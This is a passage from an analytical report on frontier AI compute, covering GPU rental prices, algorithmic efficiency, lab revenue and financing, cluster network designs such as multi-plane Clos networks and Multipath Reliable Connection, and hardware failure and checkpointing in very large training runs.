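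In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Cooper sees a bigger problem in accounting rules that let them group different assets together and apply changes only to future years.

Rental prices have mostly contradicted Burry so far. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. In September 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported cloud prices of $3.28 per hour for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200. The B200 cost about twice as much as the H100 and does rather more than twice the arithmetic, so it was only slightly cheaper per operation. Customers paid 39 per cent more for an H200 than for an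 H100 solely to get its larger and faster memory.

These prices partly reflect a shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers between October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so the comparison is rough. In November 2026 the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported that H100 rents had risen by almost 60 per cent in a year, possibly because tighter credit had made it harder to buy new chips (*英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*). Late that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

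The relevant figure for a developer trying to stay ahead is replacement value, Rajgopal's term for the present cost of buying the same useful work. High rents raise that cost and slow rivals. They also let the leader recover money by renting out old chips, though often to those same rivals. Both effects will weaken if the late-November surplus lasts.

### Better algorithms

The compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year, according to the central estimate used earlier to calculate the best run length. Epoch AI's range for this algorithmic progress is two- to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years. At the ends of the range, it would take 2.5 × 10²⁶ or 2.8 × 10²⁵, a ninefold difference.

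Combined with cheaper chips, the central rate means that a training run costing $1 billion today would cost about $250 million next year. It also shortens how long a lead lasts. If a rival's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and its methods improve threefold, its effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 9.9-fold. The rival can then match the result of a run twice as large as its current one after about three and a half months, instead of the seven it would take from compute growth alone.

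*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt two assumptions behind these estimates, that progress is steady and that it helps everyone equally. It starts from a 2024 estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny scale by current standards, the gain may have been only 20-fold over the decade, or about 1.35-fold a year.

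Replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer used in today's language models accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms. Most of the rest came from switching to the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and training tokens. Researchers published both changes, and every developer could use them. But if the benefit grows with the size of a training run, the developers with the largest runs gain most.

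*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by looking for models that match the abilities of earlier ones with less compute. It has too few models trained at widely different scales to test whether these efficiency gains depend on scale. A threefold annual gain is therefore a reasonable average for past frontier models but an unreliable forecast for any one rival.

Finished models spread too, and they can matter more than published methods. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best such model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A company can reach that level by downloading the model, without a training run of its own.

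### Revenue and long contracts

The simplest reply to the argument that a purchased lead fades is that the leader can use revenue from its current models to buy more compute. Josh You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

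That spending took up 58 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, up from 48 per cent the quarter before, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news item on the company's stock market filing. Anthropic has also committed to more than $895 billion of future spending, about half of it due before the end of 2030. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that it needs "significant" revenue growth to pay. The part due by 2030 averages about $105 billion a year, roughly one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Much of that revenue depends on usage, so customers can leave while Anthropic still owes for the compute.

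Low revenue is also less of a barrier to challengers than it seems, because suppliers help finance their customers. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors then committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the other $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent, partly because those lenders are repaid last.

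Broadcom benefits from having many strong customers. The company and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW of capacity for several developers by 2028. But investors still need confidence in the borrower, and a challenger without Anthropic's growth would probably get worse terms.

Long contracts are a second way for a leader to protect its position, because no one else can use the chips it has reserved. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year leases, often taking 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips or more at a time. In spring 2026 they were also renewing their H100 leases, which kept older chips from returning to the market. Customers had already booked all new capacity due by August or September.

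Late buyers can pay much more for compute. Anthropic's third-quarter spending included $5 billion of short-term compute that cost markedly more than the same compute under multi-year agreements. But multi-year agreements protect a lead only while compute is scarce. In a surplus, a rival can buy at the lower price while the leader keeps paying its contract price.

According to Epoch AI, the share of AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent in late 2025. But most of these companies rent capacity out, so this concentration does not by itself give one developer a larger lead.

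### Research that runs on compute

Extra compute may also make a lead grow by speeding up research. Developers test new methods on smaller models before using them in a large run. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and at larger scales. This could matter a great deal if some methods improve results only in large runs, since a company with few chips might wrongly discard them.

For example, a leader and a rival start with equally good algorithms, the leader has twice the compute, and both grow their compute at the same rate. The rival's algorithms improve threefold a year. If the leader's extra compute makes its research s times as fast, its algorithms improve 3ˢ-fold a year.

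| Speed of the leader's research, relative to the rival's | Leader's algorithmic gain in a year | Lead in effective compute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 10% faster | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 40% faster | 4.7-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Twice as fast | 9.0-fold | 6.0-fold |

The table assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the leader's methods reach the rival after six months, through publications or departing staff, the gap in algorithms can never exceed half a year of the leader's progress, which is a factor of about 2.2 in the third case. The leader's advantage in algorithms therefore depends as much on secrecy as on research speed.

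AI systems that do research strengthen the argument because they let a company turn compute directly into research. A leader could run more AI researchers, which would find better algorithms. Those algorithms would make the next AI researchers better or cheaper to run. These systems can work in parallel on separate groups of chips, so a company can use its whole fleet for them without connecting it into one training cluster.

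OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of AI coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay, according to Epoch AI. Existing chips are also getting better at this work. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

The spending figures measure how much OpenAI uses the agents, not how much they speed up its research. Agents may produce ideas faster than the company can test them, and the tests need chips that could otherwise run agents or serve customers. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the extra research effort may bring only a small gain.

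Faster progress would still change what a short lead is worth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company six months ahead has about three times as much as its rivals. If AI research raised growth to a hundredfold a year, it would have ten times as much. But a twofold lead would shrink from three and a half months to less than two. Acceleration therefore helps a leader whose rivals take a fixed time to copy it, but hurts one that only has a fixed multiple of their compute.

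### When a lead grows

A lead in effective compute grows when

leader's compute growth × leader's algorithmic gain > rival's compute growth × rival's algorithmic gain

where the rival's gain includes whatever it copies. If the rival's compute grows fourfold a year and the leader's threefold, the leader's algorithmic gain has to be a third larger than the rival's each year, for example fourfold against threefold, just to keep the lead from shrinking. Three developments would make a growing lead more likely:

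- **Scarce supply:** the leader holds long contracts for chips, and rivals cannot get comparable ones at a similar price.
- **Uneven funding:** the leader's revenue grows faster than its costs, while suppliers and lenders become less willing to back challengers.
- **Fast, private research:** extra compute speeds up the leader's research considerably, and rivals take a long time to learn its methods.

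The evidence for the first two is mixed. Compute was scarce for most of 2026, but SpaceX still leased its chips to a competitor, and Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars while it was well behind OpenAI in compute. The third could outweigh both, but it depends on research gains that developers have little reason to reveal.

Slower growth in the supply of chips would help leaders in a different way. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20 per cent and grew a third faster than the total, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could not grow much faster than the world's supply, and companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year to keep up fourfold annual growth. If growth fell to twofold, a company with twice a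 rival's compute would be a full year ahead, and the rival could gain ground quickly only by taking capacity from someone else.

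## Can a network connect a million chips without slowing them?

Extra chips speed up a training run only if the network can carry the traffic they add. The largest documented job used 75,000 GPUs, while the largest site already has the capacity of almost 1.5 million H100s. A network for a million chips needs enough ports to reach all of them. It also has to deliver all data on time when every chip sends at once, which has proved harder.

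### How many chips a network can reach

Most AI clusters use a Clos network, a design the engineer Charles Clos described in 1953. Its modern form is also called a fat tree. It connects chips through tiers of identical switches, which pass packets of data between ports. Each switch in the bottom tier uses half its ports for chips and half for switches in the tier above, so it can send data up as fast as the chips send data to it. This gives the network full bisection bandwidth, meaning the chips in one half can all send data to the other half at full speed.

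The number of ports per switch, k, determines how many chips the network can join. Each bottom switch serves k/2 chips, and each upper switch can reach k bottom switches, so two tiers join

k × k/2 = k²/2 chips

In a three-tier network of k-port switches, the lower two tiers form pods of k/2 × k/2 chips, and each top switch can connect k pods, for a total of k³/4 chips.

Araujo and colleagues apply this to a 51.2 terabit-per-second (Tb/s) switch, which can serve 64 ports at 800 Gb/s each. Two tiers of these switches can connect only 2,048 chips and three tiers can connect 65,536, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would need a fourth tier or slower connections between its parts.

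Their solution splits each chip's 800 Gb/s link into eight 100 Gb/s links, each leading to a separate network called a plane. The same switch then has 512 ports, and two tiers join 131,072 chips. Each chip still has 800 Gb/s in total.

The formulas also account for the reductions in switches and optical parts mentioned earlier. A network of N chips needs 2N/k switches in every tier except the top one, which needs N/k. Three tiers of 64-port switches therefore take 5N/64 switches, while eight planes with two tiers of 512-port switches take 8 × 3N/512, or 3N/64, which is three-fifths as many. Data crosses two sets of cables instead of three, so the network needs two-thirds as many optical parts.

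Other companies have reached the same design. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) recommends several parallel planes with few tiers and many ports per switch, based on NVIDIA's experience with large training clusters. Google's Virgo network, which Siman-Tov and Singh describe, also has two tiers and several planes. It connects up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips with a bisection bandwidth of 47 million Gb/s, or about 350 Gb/s per chip.

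OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job ran on a less divided version, with four planes of 200 Gb/s each. At that speed, a 51.2 Tb/s switch has 256 ports, and two tiers of switches can connect only 32,768 chips at full bandwidth. So the job probably used several such networks together, perhaps one for each of the four network cards in a server.

### From 131,072 chips to a million

Two tiers of switches with k ports each can connect at most k²/2 chips at full bandwidth, so a million chips would require switches with at least 1,415 ports. Newer switches have twice the capacity, 102.4 Tb/s, but *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) lists configurations with no more than 512 ports, at 200 Gb/s each. They can double each chip's bandwidth, but two tiers still connect at most 131,072 chips, so a million chips at full bandwidth need a third tier.

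| Design, using 51.2 Tb/s switches | Most chips it can join | Switches per 1,000 chips | Sets of cables | Switches on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 Gb/s plane, three tiers | 65,536 | 78 | 3 | 5 |
| One 800 Gb/s plane, four tiers | 2,097,152 | 109 | 4 | 7 |
| Eight 100 Gb/s planes, two tiers | 131,072 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| Eight 100 Gb/s planes, three tiers | 33,554,432 | 78 | 3 | 5 |

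A million-chip network with three tiers would have about 78,000 switches. Each chip would need two-thirds more switching equipment and 50% more cables than in the two-tier design. The same three tiers could connect more than 30 million chips, so growing past a million would not cause a sudden jump in equipment per chip.

A developer can avoid the third tier, as Google does, by building several two-tier networks and connecting them with less bandwidth. Google Cloud says it can join 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. It also advertises "near-linear scaling for up to a million TPU 8t chips", but this describes the system's intended performance, not a particular training run.

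### Why enough bandwidth can still leave chips waiting

Full bisection bandwidth guarantees that the network has enough total capacity, but not that traffic spreads evenly over it. Conventional Ethernet networks for AI choose a path more or less at random for each transfer and send all its packets along that path so that they arrive in order.

Suppose 256 transfers leave a switch that has 256 links to the tier above, and each transfer picks a link at random. About 37 per cent of the links will carry nothing, and the busiest will usually carry four or five transfers. Those transfers take four or five times as long as they would if each had its own link, and in synchronous training every chip waits for them.

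Araujo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a 64-GPU test. During a ring all-reduce, conventional Ethernet with one path per transfer reached only about half the possible speed. Splitting each transfer into several parts helped, but going beyond eight parts added little.

Delays also arise when many chips send to the same receiver, which network engineers call incast. If seven senders share one receiver's link, each gets only a seventh of its speed, whatever paths the data takes. Incast does more harm to other traffic. Many conventional networks avoid losing packets by making senders pause when a queue fills up, and the pauses can spread back through the network to transfers that don't involve the crowded receiver.

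*From Transport to Collectives* (Jose, 2026) shows how much an unrelated transfer can slow down when seven chips send data to a neighbour of its receiver. The transfer's speed fell to 55 Gb/s on a 400 Gb/s link. Jose's chart shows 100 Gb/s for a conventional network with extra congestion control, but according to Araujo and colleagues, this was the speed in the worst one-second intervals. In another setting, the same congestion control reduced the transfer's speed by only about 25 per cent. The test used just 16 servers with one GPU each.

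Equipment faults are a third source of delay. Araujo and colleagues cite a study of 180,000 switches in which software bugs caused 17 per cent of failures. They have also seen switches that appeared to work normally but had stopped forwarding packets, so the network kept sending traffic to them. A large cluster has so many links that some are always failing. OpenAI's training networks have millions of links, according to its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

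### How Multipath Reliable Connection works

OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers developed Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) to deal with all of these delays. It is a set of rules for sending data between chips, built into their network cards. MRC extends an existing Ethernet standard called RoCE, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. A transfer works as follows:

1. When two chips open a connection, the sender's network card picks typically 128 to 256 paths, divided equally among the planes.
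2. It sends each packet along a different path from the one before. Packets may arrive out of order, but each carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiver can store it at once.
3. A switch whose queue is growing marks some of the packets passing through. The receiver reports the marks, and the sender avoids that path for a while.
4. The receiver also reports exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. It stops using any path that has lost a packet and replaces it with a spare.
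5. If a switch has no room for a packet, it can cut off the data and send on the short header with priority. The receiver then asks for the packet again immediately. It also knows that the cause was crowding and not a broken link.
6. The sender tests abandoned paths with small probe packets and starts using them again once enough probes get through.

The switches don't mark packets on the last link to the receiver. Congestion there usually means too many chips are sending to the same chip, which a different path would not fix.

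With MRC, the sender also chooses the route. It writes the list of switches into the packet's address, and each switch looks up the next one in a table that never changes. In most data centres, switches exchange information about which links work and recalculate routes after a failure. The engineers turned off this automatic rerouting because it interfered with MRC's own choice of paths. MRC can avoid a failed path within tens of microseconds, while OpenAI says a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to settle on new routes.

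Fixed routes also make faults easier to find. Every server sends probes along known paths, and together these probes test every link in the network once a millisecond. If probes reach the bottom switch but fail beyond it, the fault must lie between the two tiers. An operator can now restart a faulty upper switch without consulting the people running the training job.

In the 64-GPU test, a single MRC connection was faster than conventional Ethernet with 16 connections per transfer. In the incast test, the unrelated transfer kept 385 of its 400 Gb/s. MRC also performed well with one packet in a thousand lost, at least for large messages. With one in a hundred lost, it reached only about a third of its intended speed, which is enough to survive a brief fault but too slow for training.

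### What happened in large training jobs

Links between the two tiers of OpenAI's network often flap, meaning they go down and soon come back. During one large job, this happened several times a minute with no measurable effect, and repairing these links became a low priority.

Faults closer to the chips still matter. In a job with 50,000 GPUs, an optical transceiver on a bottom switch failed repeatedly for about a minute. In each of three servers used by the job, one network card lost one of its four links. The whole job slowed by about 25 per cent because the other chips had to wait for the three with slower connections. It recovered as soon as the failures stopped, having lost roughly 200 chip-hours of work, a trivial amount. According to OpenAI, losing a link between a chip and its switch would have ended the job before MRC.

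Operators had to restart four upper-tier switches during a job with 75,000 GPUs. Araujo and colleagues describe one case, in which a switch stopped forwarding packets while appearing to work. About a quarter of the job's connections lost packets, some 580,000 in all. Throughput dipped briefly until the network cards found other paths, and restarting the switch had no effect on the job.

Laboratory measurements suggest that adding a tier of switches adds little delay. A two-byte message took 5.09 microseconds between chips on the same bottom switch and 6.54 microseconds through the upper tier. Large transfers reached 770 of 800 Gb/s in both cases. If a third tier adds about as much delay as the second, the time would rise to about 8 microseconds. Distance soon matters more, since a signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of glass fibre.

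Some single points of failure remain. All of a network card's links pass through one transceiver at the chip's end, so if that transceiver flaps, the card loses every path at once and its connections fail. OpenAI has seen this happen in large jobs, though rarely, and a different optical design might prevent it. When the link between a card and its switch loses many packets without failing completely, MRC can't identify which end is at fault, so a separate monitoring program has to find and block the bad link. MRC also doesn't keep a run going after a chip or server fails.

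These results are good evidence that a network can stay up during very large jobs, but weaker evidence about speed, because the companies that built MRC published them and the direct comparisons with conventional Ethernet used at most 64 GPUs. In the largest speed test, each of the 42,000 GPUs reached up to 92 of a possible 100 GB/s, but it exchanged data with only one neighbour, which is easy for a network to handle. MFU figures for the 50,000- and 75,000-GPU jobs would show more directly how much time the chips spent waiting.

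### Meta's cheaper network and the software it needs

Meta has accepted less bandwidth between distant chips. Si and colleagues describe a network for more than 100,000 GPUs spread over several nearby buildings. Each building is divided into zones and has three tiers of switches. Direct links connect the top tiers of the buildings.

Connections between zones are oversubscribed by 1 to 2.8, so if every chip sends to another zone at once, each gets only 1/2.8 of its full speed. Connections between buildings have the same ratio. The network Meta used for Llama 3 had a ratio of 1 to 7. For a chip with a 400 Gb/s link, the lower oversubscription raises the guaranteed speed between zones from 57 to 143 Gb/s.

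Oversubscription saves switches and cables, and careful job placement can avoid most of the slowdown it causes. In the ring all-reduce for a 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, each chip sends about 35 GB, which takes 0.35 seconds at 800 Gb/s. If every chip sent all of this to another zone, the exchange would take almost a second. But if the ring passes through all the servers in one zone before entering the next, nearly all of the traffic stays inside the zones. OpenAI's engineers wanted full bandwidth to place jobs more freely, while Meta saves on hardware and relies more on its software.

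Distance also matters, because latency between Meta's buildings is about 30 times that within a rack. To keep a high-latency path full, a chip must send more data before the first confirmation comes back. At 100 GB/s, a 10-microsecond delay requires 1 MB in transit, and a 100-microsecond delay requires 10 MB. If a chip sends much more than that, queues build up in the switches.

Meta wrote a communication library, NCCLX, partly to manage this balance. NVIDIA's standard library, NCCL, uses some of the GPU's processing units to copy data into buffers before sending it, which leaves fewer units for the model's arithmetic. In NCCLX, the server's CPU controls the transfer, and the network card reads the data directly from its original location in the GPU's memory.

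Meta's NCCLX software shortened the training steps of its Llama 4 models by up to 12 per cent. At that upper figure, a cluster of 100,000 chips would complete as many steps per day as nearly 114,000 without it. On 96,000 GPUs, it also started jobs up to 11 times as fast. These gains came from software alone, which supports the argument that operating skill is worth as much as a large order of chips. But Meta has published the code, so rivals can copy much of the gain.

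### Torus networks and optical switches

Google's scale-up network, the wrap-around grid described earlier, is called a torus. It has no central switches, and each chip connects directly to six neighbours.

*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the torus with a three-tier Clos network mathematically, assuming 400 Gb/s links in both. Neither was better for every kind of exchange. The table gives the paper's estimates for two real models.

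| Exchange | Torus | Clos |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce of gradients, 462-billion-parameter model | 4.83 s | 1.12 s |
| All-gather for tensor parallelism, same model | 0.009 s | 0.018 s |
| All-to-all between experts, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.282 s | 0.035 s |

The torus is faster for the all-gather mainly because each chip can receive over several links at once. If both networks gave each chip the same total bandwidth, most of this advantage would disappear. The Clos network is faster for the all-to-all exchange because it has full bisection bandwidth, whereas messages in a torus compete for the intermediate links.

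The all-reduce comparison is less convincing. McClure and colleagues assume that chips pass on the whole gradient at each stage, although they note that splitting it into pieces can be more efficient. With the ring method described earlier, the 7.2 GB message they give for this model would take about 0.3 seconds on either network. The Clos network's large lead therefore comes from the exchange method they chose.

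A torus also needs more careful planning. Scattering a group's chips at random over a three-dimensional torus roughly triples the delay and triples the transfer time for all-to-all exchanges. Placement makes almost no difference in a Clos network with full bandwidth. A broken link generally reduces performance more in a torus, although it affects an all-reduce less there. McClure and colleagues leave out queues and assume that transfers never collide where there is enough capacity, so a real Clos network needs something like MRC to perform as well as it does in their model.

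Their best overall design joins several tori with a Clos network. It cut the time for DeepSeek-V3's expert exchange to 0.018 seconds, but it was slower than either simple design at that model's all-gather. Google uses the same combination, joining TPU 8t pods with Virgo.

Google uses optical circuit switches, which connect one fibre to another without reading the packets, to let operators divide a large torus into smaller ones. For the TPU 8i, a chip meant mainly for running finished models, Google replaced the torus with tightly connected groups of chips joined by optical switches. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that this reduces the longest path among 1,024 chips from 16 hops to 7.

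*Opus* (2026) proposes replacing all the electrical switches between racks with optical ones, and estimates that this would also cut network power by a factor of 15 in clusters of 512 to 2,048 B200 chips, with a small loss of performance. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) cites a design that uses optical transceivers with built-in switching to join chips across a whole data centre, at a reported 31 per cent of the cost of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. But an optical circuit switch connects each port to only one other at a time, so it suits predictable traffic better than expert exchanges, which change with every batch.

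### Larger scale-up networks

Faster links within a rack reduce the load on the network between racks. NVIDIA's GB200 racks connect 72 chips at 1.8 TB/s per chip, or 0.9 TB/s in each direction.

In the earlier example of the 70-billion-parameter model, each copy occupies eight chips, so a 72-chip rack holds nine copies. These copies can first add up their gradients inside the rack, which takes about 0.03 seconds. Each chip then needs to exchange only a ninth as much data with other racks, which takes about 0.04 seconds. The total is 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for separate eight-chip servers. With 32,768 chips, the backward pass lasts 0.14 seconds, so the whole exchange can overlap with it, whereas more than half of the exchange could not with eight-chip servers.

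This gives a simple rule for how much work each chip needs. If G chips share a fast network, each with a link of W bytes per second to the outside and a sustained speed of F FLOP per second, the gradient exchange between groups stays hidden when

tokens per chip in each step ≥ F / (G × W)

The minimum number of tokens per chip doesn't depend on model size, because a larger model increases the arithmetic and the gradient by the same factor. For chips that sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and have 800 Gb/s links, the minimum is 1,250 tokens per chip with groups of 8 and about 139 with groups of 72. The rule is for dense models and ignores latency and other traffic. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per chip.

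### What the network costs

The earlier breakdown of Colossus 2 put the scale-out network, storage and other equipment at about 15 per cent of the cost of its first phase. Most estimates of how this share grows with cluster size come from people with an interest in the answer. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which sells networking chips, said these chips make up 5 to 10 per cent of spending on AI chips and will reach 15 to 20 per cent in clusters of 500,000 to a million processors, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Networking chips and modules for AI data centers*. Creative Strategies' *Copper to Fiber* claims that connections' share of total cluster cost nearly triples as clusters grow.

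The number of switches and cables explains only part of such an increase. Moving from two tiers to three adds 50 to 67 per cent to the network's hardware per chip. If the network makes up 15 per cent of the cluster's total cost, this raises the cost per chip by about 8 to 10 per cent. Longer cables raise the cost further because they need more expensive transceivers. Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics* reports that at 400 Gb/s and above, optical parts sometimes cost more than the switch ports they plug into.

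Developers can also spend less on the network. Multi-Plane HyperX describes a design in which switches connect directly to one another, without upper tiers. For about 65,000 chips, it calculates a cost per connection 28 per cent lower than that of a multi-plane fat tree.

In a cluster of 400,000 GPUs with three network tiers and ordinary transceivers, the transceivers use about 10 per cent as much power as the computing equipment, according to an NVIDIA estimate cited by The AI Investor, a newsletter. Building the optical parts into the switches and removing a tier would reduce this to 1 per cent and cut the cluster's total power use by 12 per cent. A site with a fixed electricity supply could then run up to about 14 per cent more chips.

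Buyers may have to wait for the equipment. A Dell'Oro market report from DRI forecasts that supply will limit sales of AI network switches for at least another one to two years. The shortage that Jin reported at Colossus 2 may therefore last.

### What a million-chip run would need

By the rule above, a million chips in racks of 72 need about 139 million tokens per training step to keep the gradient exchange hidden. That is slightly more than the critical batch size of 105 to 136 million tokens that the earlier formulas predict for a run on 260 trillion tokens, so a million-chip run is just about practical for a very large model on current racks. Larger scale-up networks would make it easier. With eight-chip servers, the run would need 1.25 billion tokens per step, far beyond the useful range. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formulas give a critical batch size of only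 about 30 million tokens, so most of the extra chips would be idle much of the time.

The software would also have to change how it passes data between racks. A ring through all 13,900 racks takes almost 27,800 rounds of communication. At 8 microseconds each, the delays alone add 0.22 seconds to every training step. A tree that combines data from the racks in pairs needs only 14 stages in each direction.

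A developer can't spread the calculations of a single layer over a million chips, because tensor traffic has to stay on the fastest links. More switches can't shorten the time a signal takes to cross the site, or remove the minimum step duration that sets the latency wall. Within those limits, extra bandwidth is mostly a matter of money. A company that can afford a million chips can also afford a third tier of switches, and designs for one are public. The network is therefore more likely to delay a well-funded developer than to stop it.

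## Can a training run continue while its hardware fails?

A network can route traffic around a broken link, but in ordinary synchronous training, one broken chip stops the whole run. The operators or their software then have to find the faulty server, swap in a spare, load a saved copy of the model and restart every chip. This happens more often in larger clusters, and each restart takes longer.

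### How often a large cluster fails

If chips fail independently and each works for an average time T between failures, a cluster of N chips has a failure every T/N on average. Doubling the number of chips halves the time between interruptions.

In 2024, Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this into one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every 3 minutes.

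Smaller clusters lose little time. NVIDIA reports less than 1 per cent downtime from hardware failures in its training runs on 2,000 to 10,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective training time of 95 to 97 per cent for a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3 at eight GPUs per server. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions.

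| Cause, at 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices, which connect parts inside a server | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in the communication library | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Everything else | 169 | 24.9% |

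Arithmetic errors were the largest cause of training interruptions until Meta began removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Switches and cables caused only about one interruption in twenty, so a network that kept working despite every broken link would prevent few of them.

### Why 100,000 GPUs lose half their time

At about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes. If each restart takes the full 10 minutes, the cluster trains for 44 per cent of the time and does the work of 44,000 GPUs that never stop. A cluster of 32,000 GPUs that trains for 96 per cent of the time does the work of about 31,000. Tripling the number of GPUs therefore increases the work done by only about 43 per cent.

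The restart has several parts:

- Finding a replacement can take five minutes if Meta returns all the GPUs to its internal cloud and requests new ones. Keeping a few spare servers ready avoids most of this delay.
- Setting up the connections between chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- Starting the software, checking the hardware and loading the saved model take about as long in a large cluster as in a small one.
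- The first training step takes about 200 seconds instead of the usual 20, because the servers have to load data in advance and compile parts of the program.

Engineers have already made connection set-up much faster. In ByteDance's tests for *MegaScale* (2024), it originally took 1,047 seconds on only 2,048 GPUs. After engineers removed most of the points where every process had to wait for all the others, it took less than 5 seconds, and less than 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues found that near 100,000 GPUs, set-up time still grows faster than cluster size, partly because some operations run one after another. Meta's 200 seconds already include its own improvements to the library.

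The estimate of 18 minutes between failures is harder to explain. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers, so a daily rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers would mean about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes is 80 a day, nearly three times as many. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the figure to estimates in one place and to production data in another, and they don't discuss the gap. New hardware often fails more in its first months, and a job spread over several buildings may have additional faults, but both explanations are guesses.

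At the lower failure rate of one every 50 minutes, ten-minute restarts would leave 80 per cent of the time for training. The 44 per cent figure therefore applies to clusters with Meta's higher failure rate, not to every cluster of 100,000 chips.

### How often to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and everything else the run needs to continue. Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save stops training for c seconds, the developer saves every t seconds, and failures come every F seconds, the share of time lost is about

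c/t + t/(2F)

Here c/t is the time spent saving. The other term is repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when

t = √(2cF)

For Llama 3, with 2.5 seconds per save and a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is about four minutes, and the run loses 2.1 per cent of its time. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval falls to 73 seconds and the loss rises to 7 per cent. At that failure rate, if each save took a minute, the best interval would be six minutes and the loss about 33 per cent.

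Saving checkpoints to the memory of other GPUs is faster than saving them to storage. Epoch AI calculates that copying Llama 3's state to four other GPUs would take 0.32 seconds. It concludes that checkpointing could keep up with failures until a cluster reached about 70 million GPUs with ordinary storage, or 560 million with copies in GPU memory.

That conclusion is too optimistic for synchronous training because the formula leaves out the restart. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs has a failure every ten minutes, which is as long as Meta's restart takes. Meta's figure of 44 per cent includes the restart but not the time spent saving progress or repeating lost work, so the true value would be lower.

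### How Meta keeps the other chips training

Data parallelism already keeps several full copies of the model. Meta's method treats each copy, or replica, as a unit that can fail without stopping the others. In its large test there were 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, and only the gradient exchange connected them. When a GPU fails, the run continues as follows:

1. The other replicas wait for the missing gradients and give up after 60 seconds.
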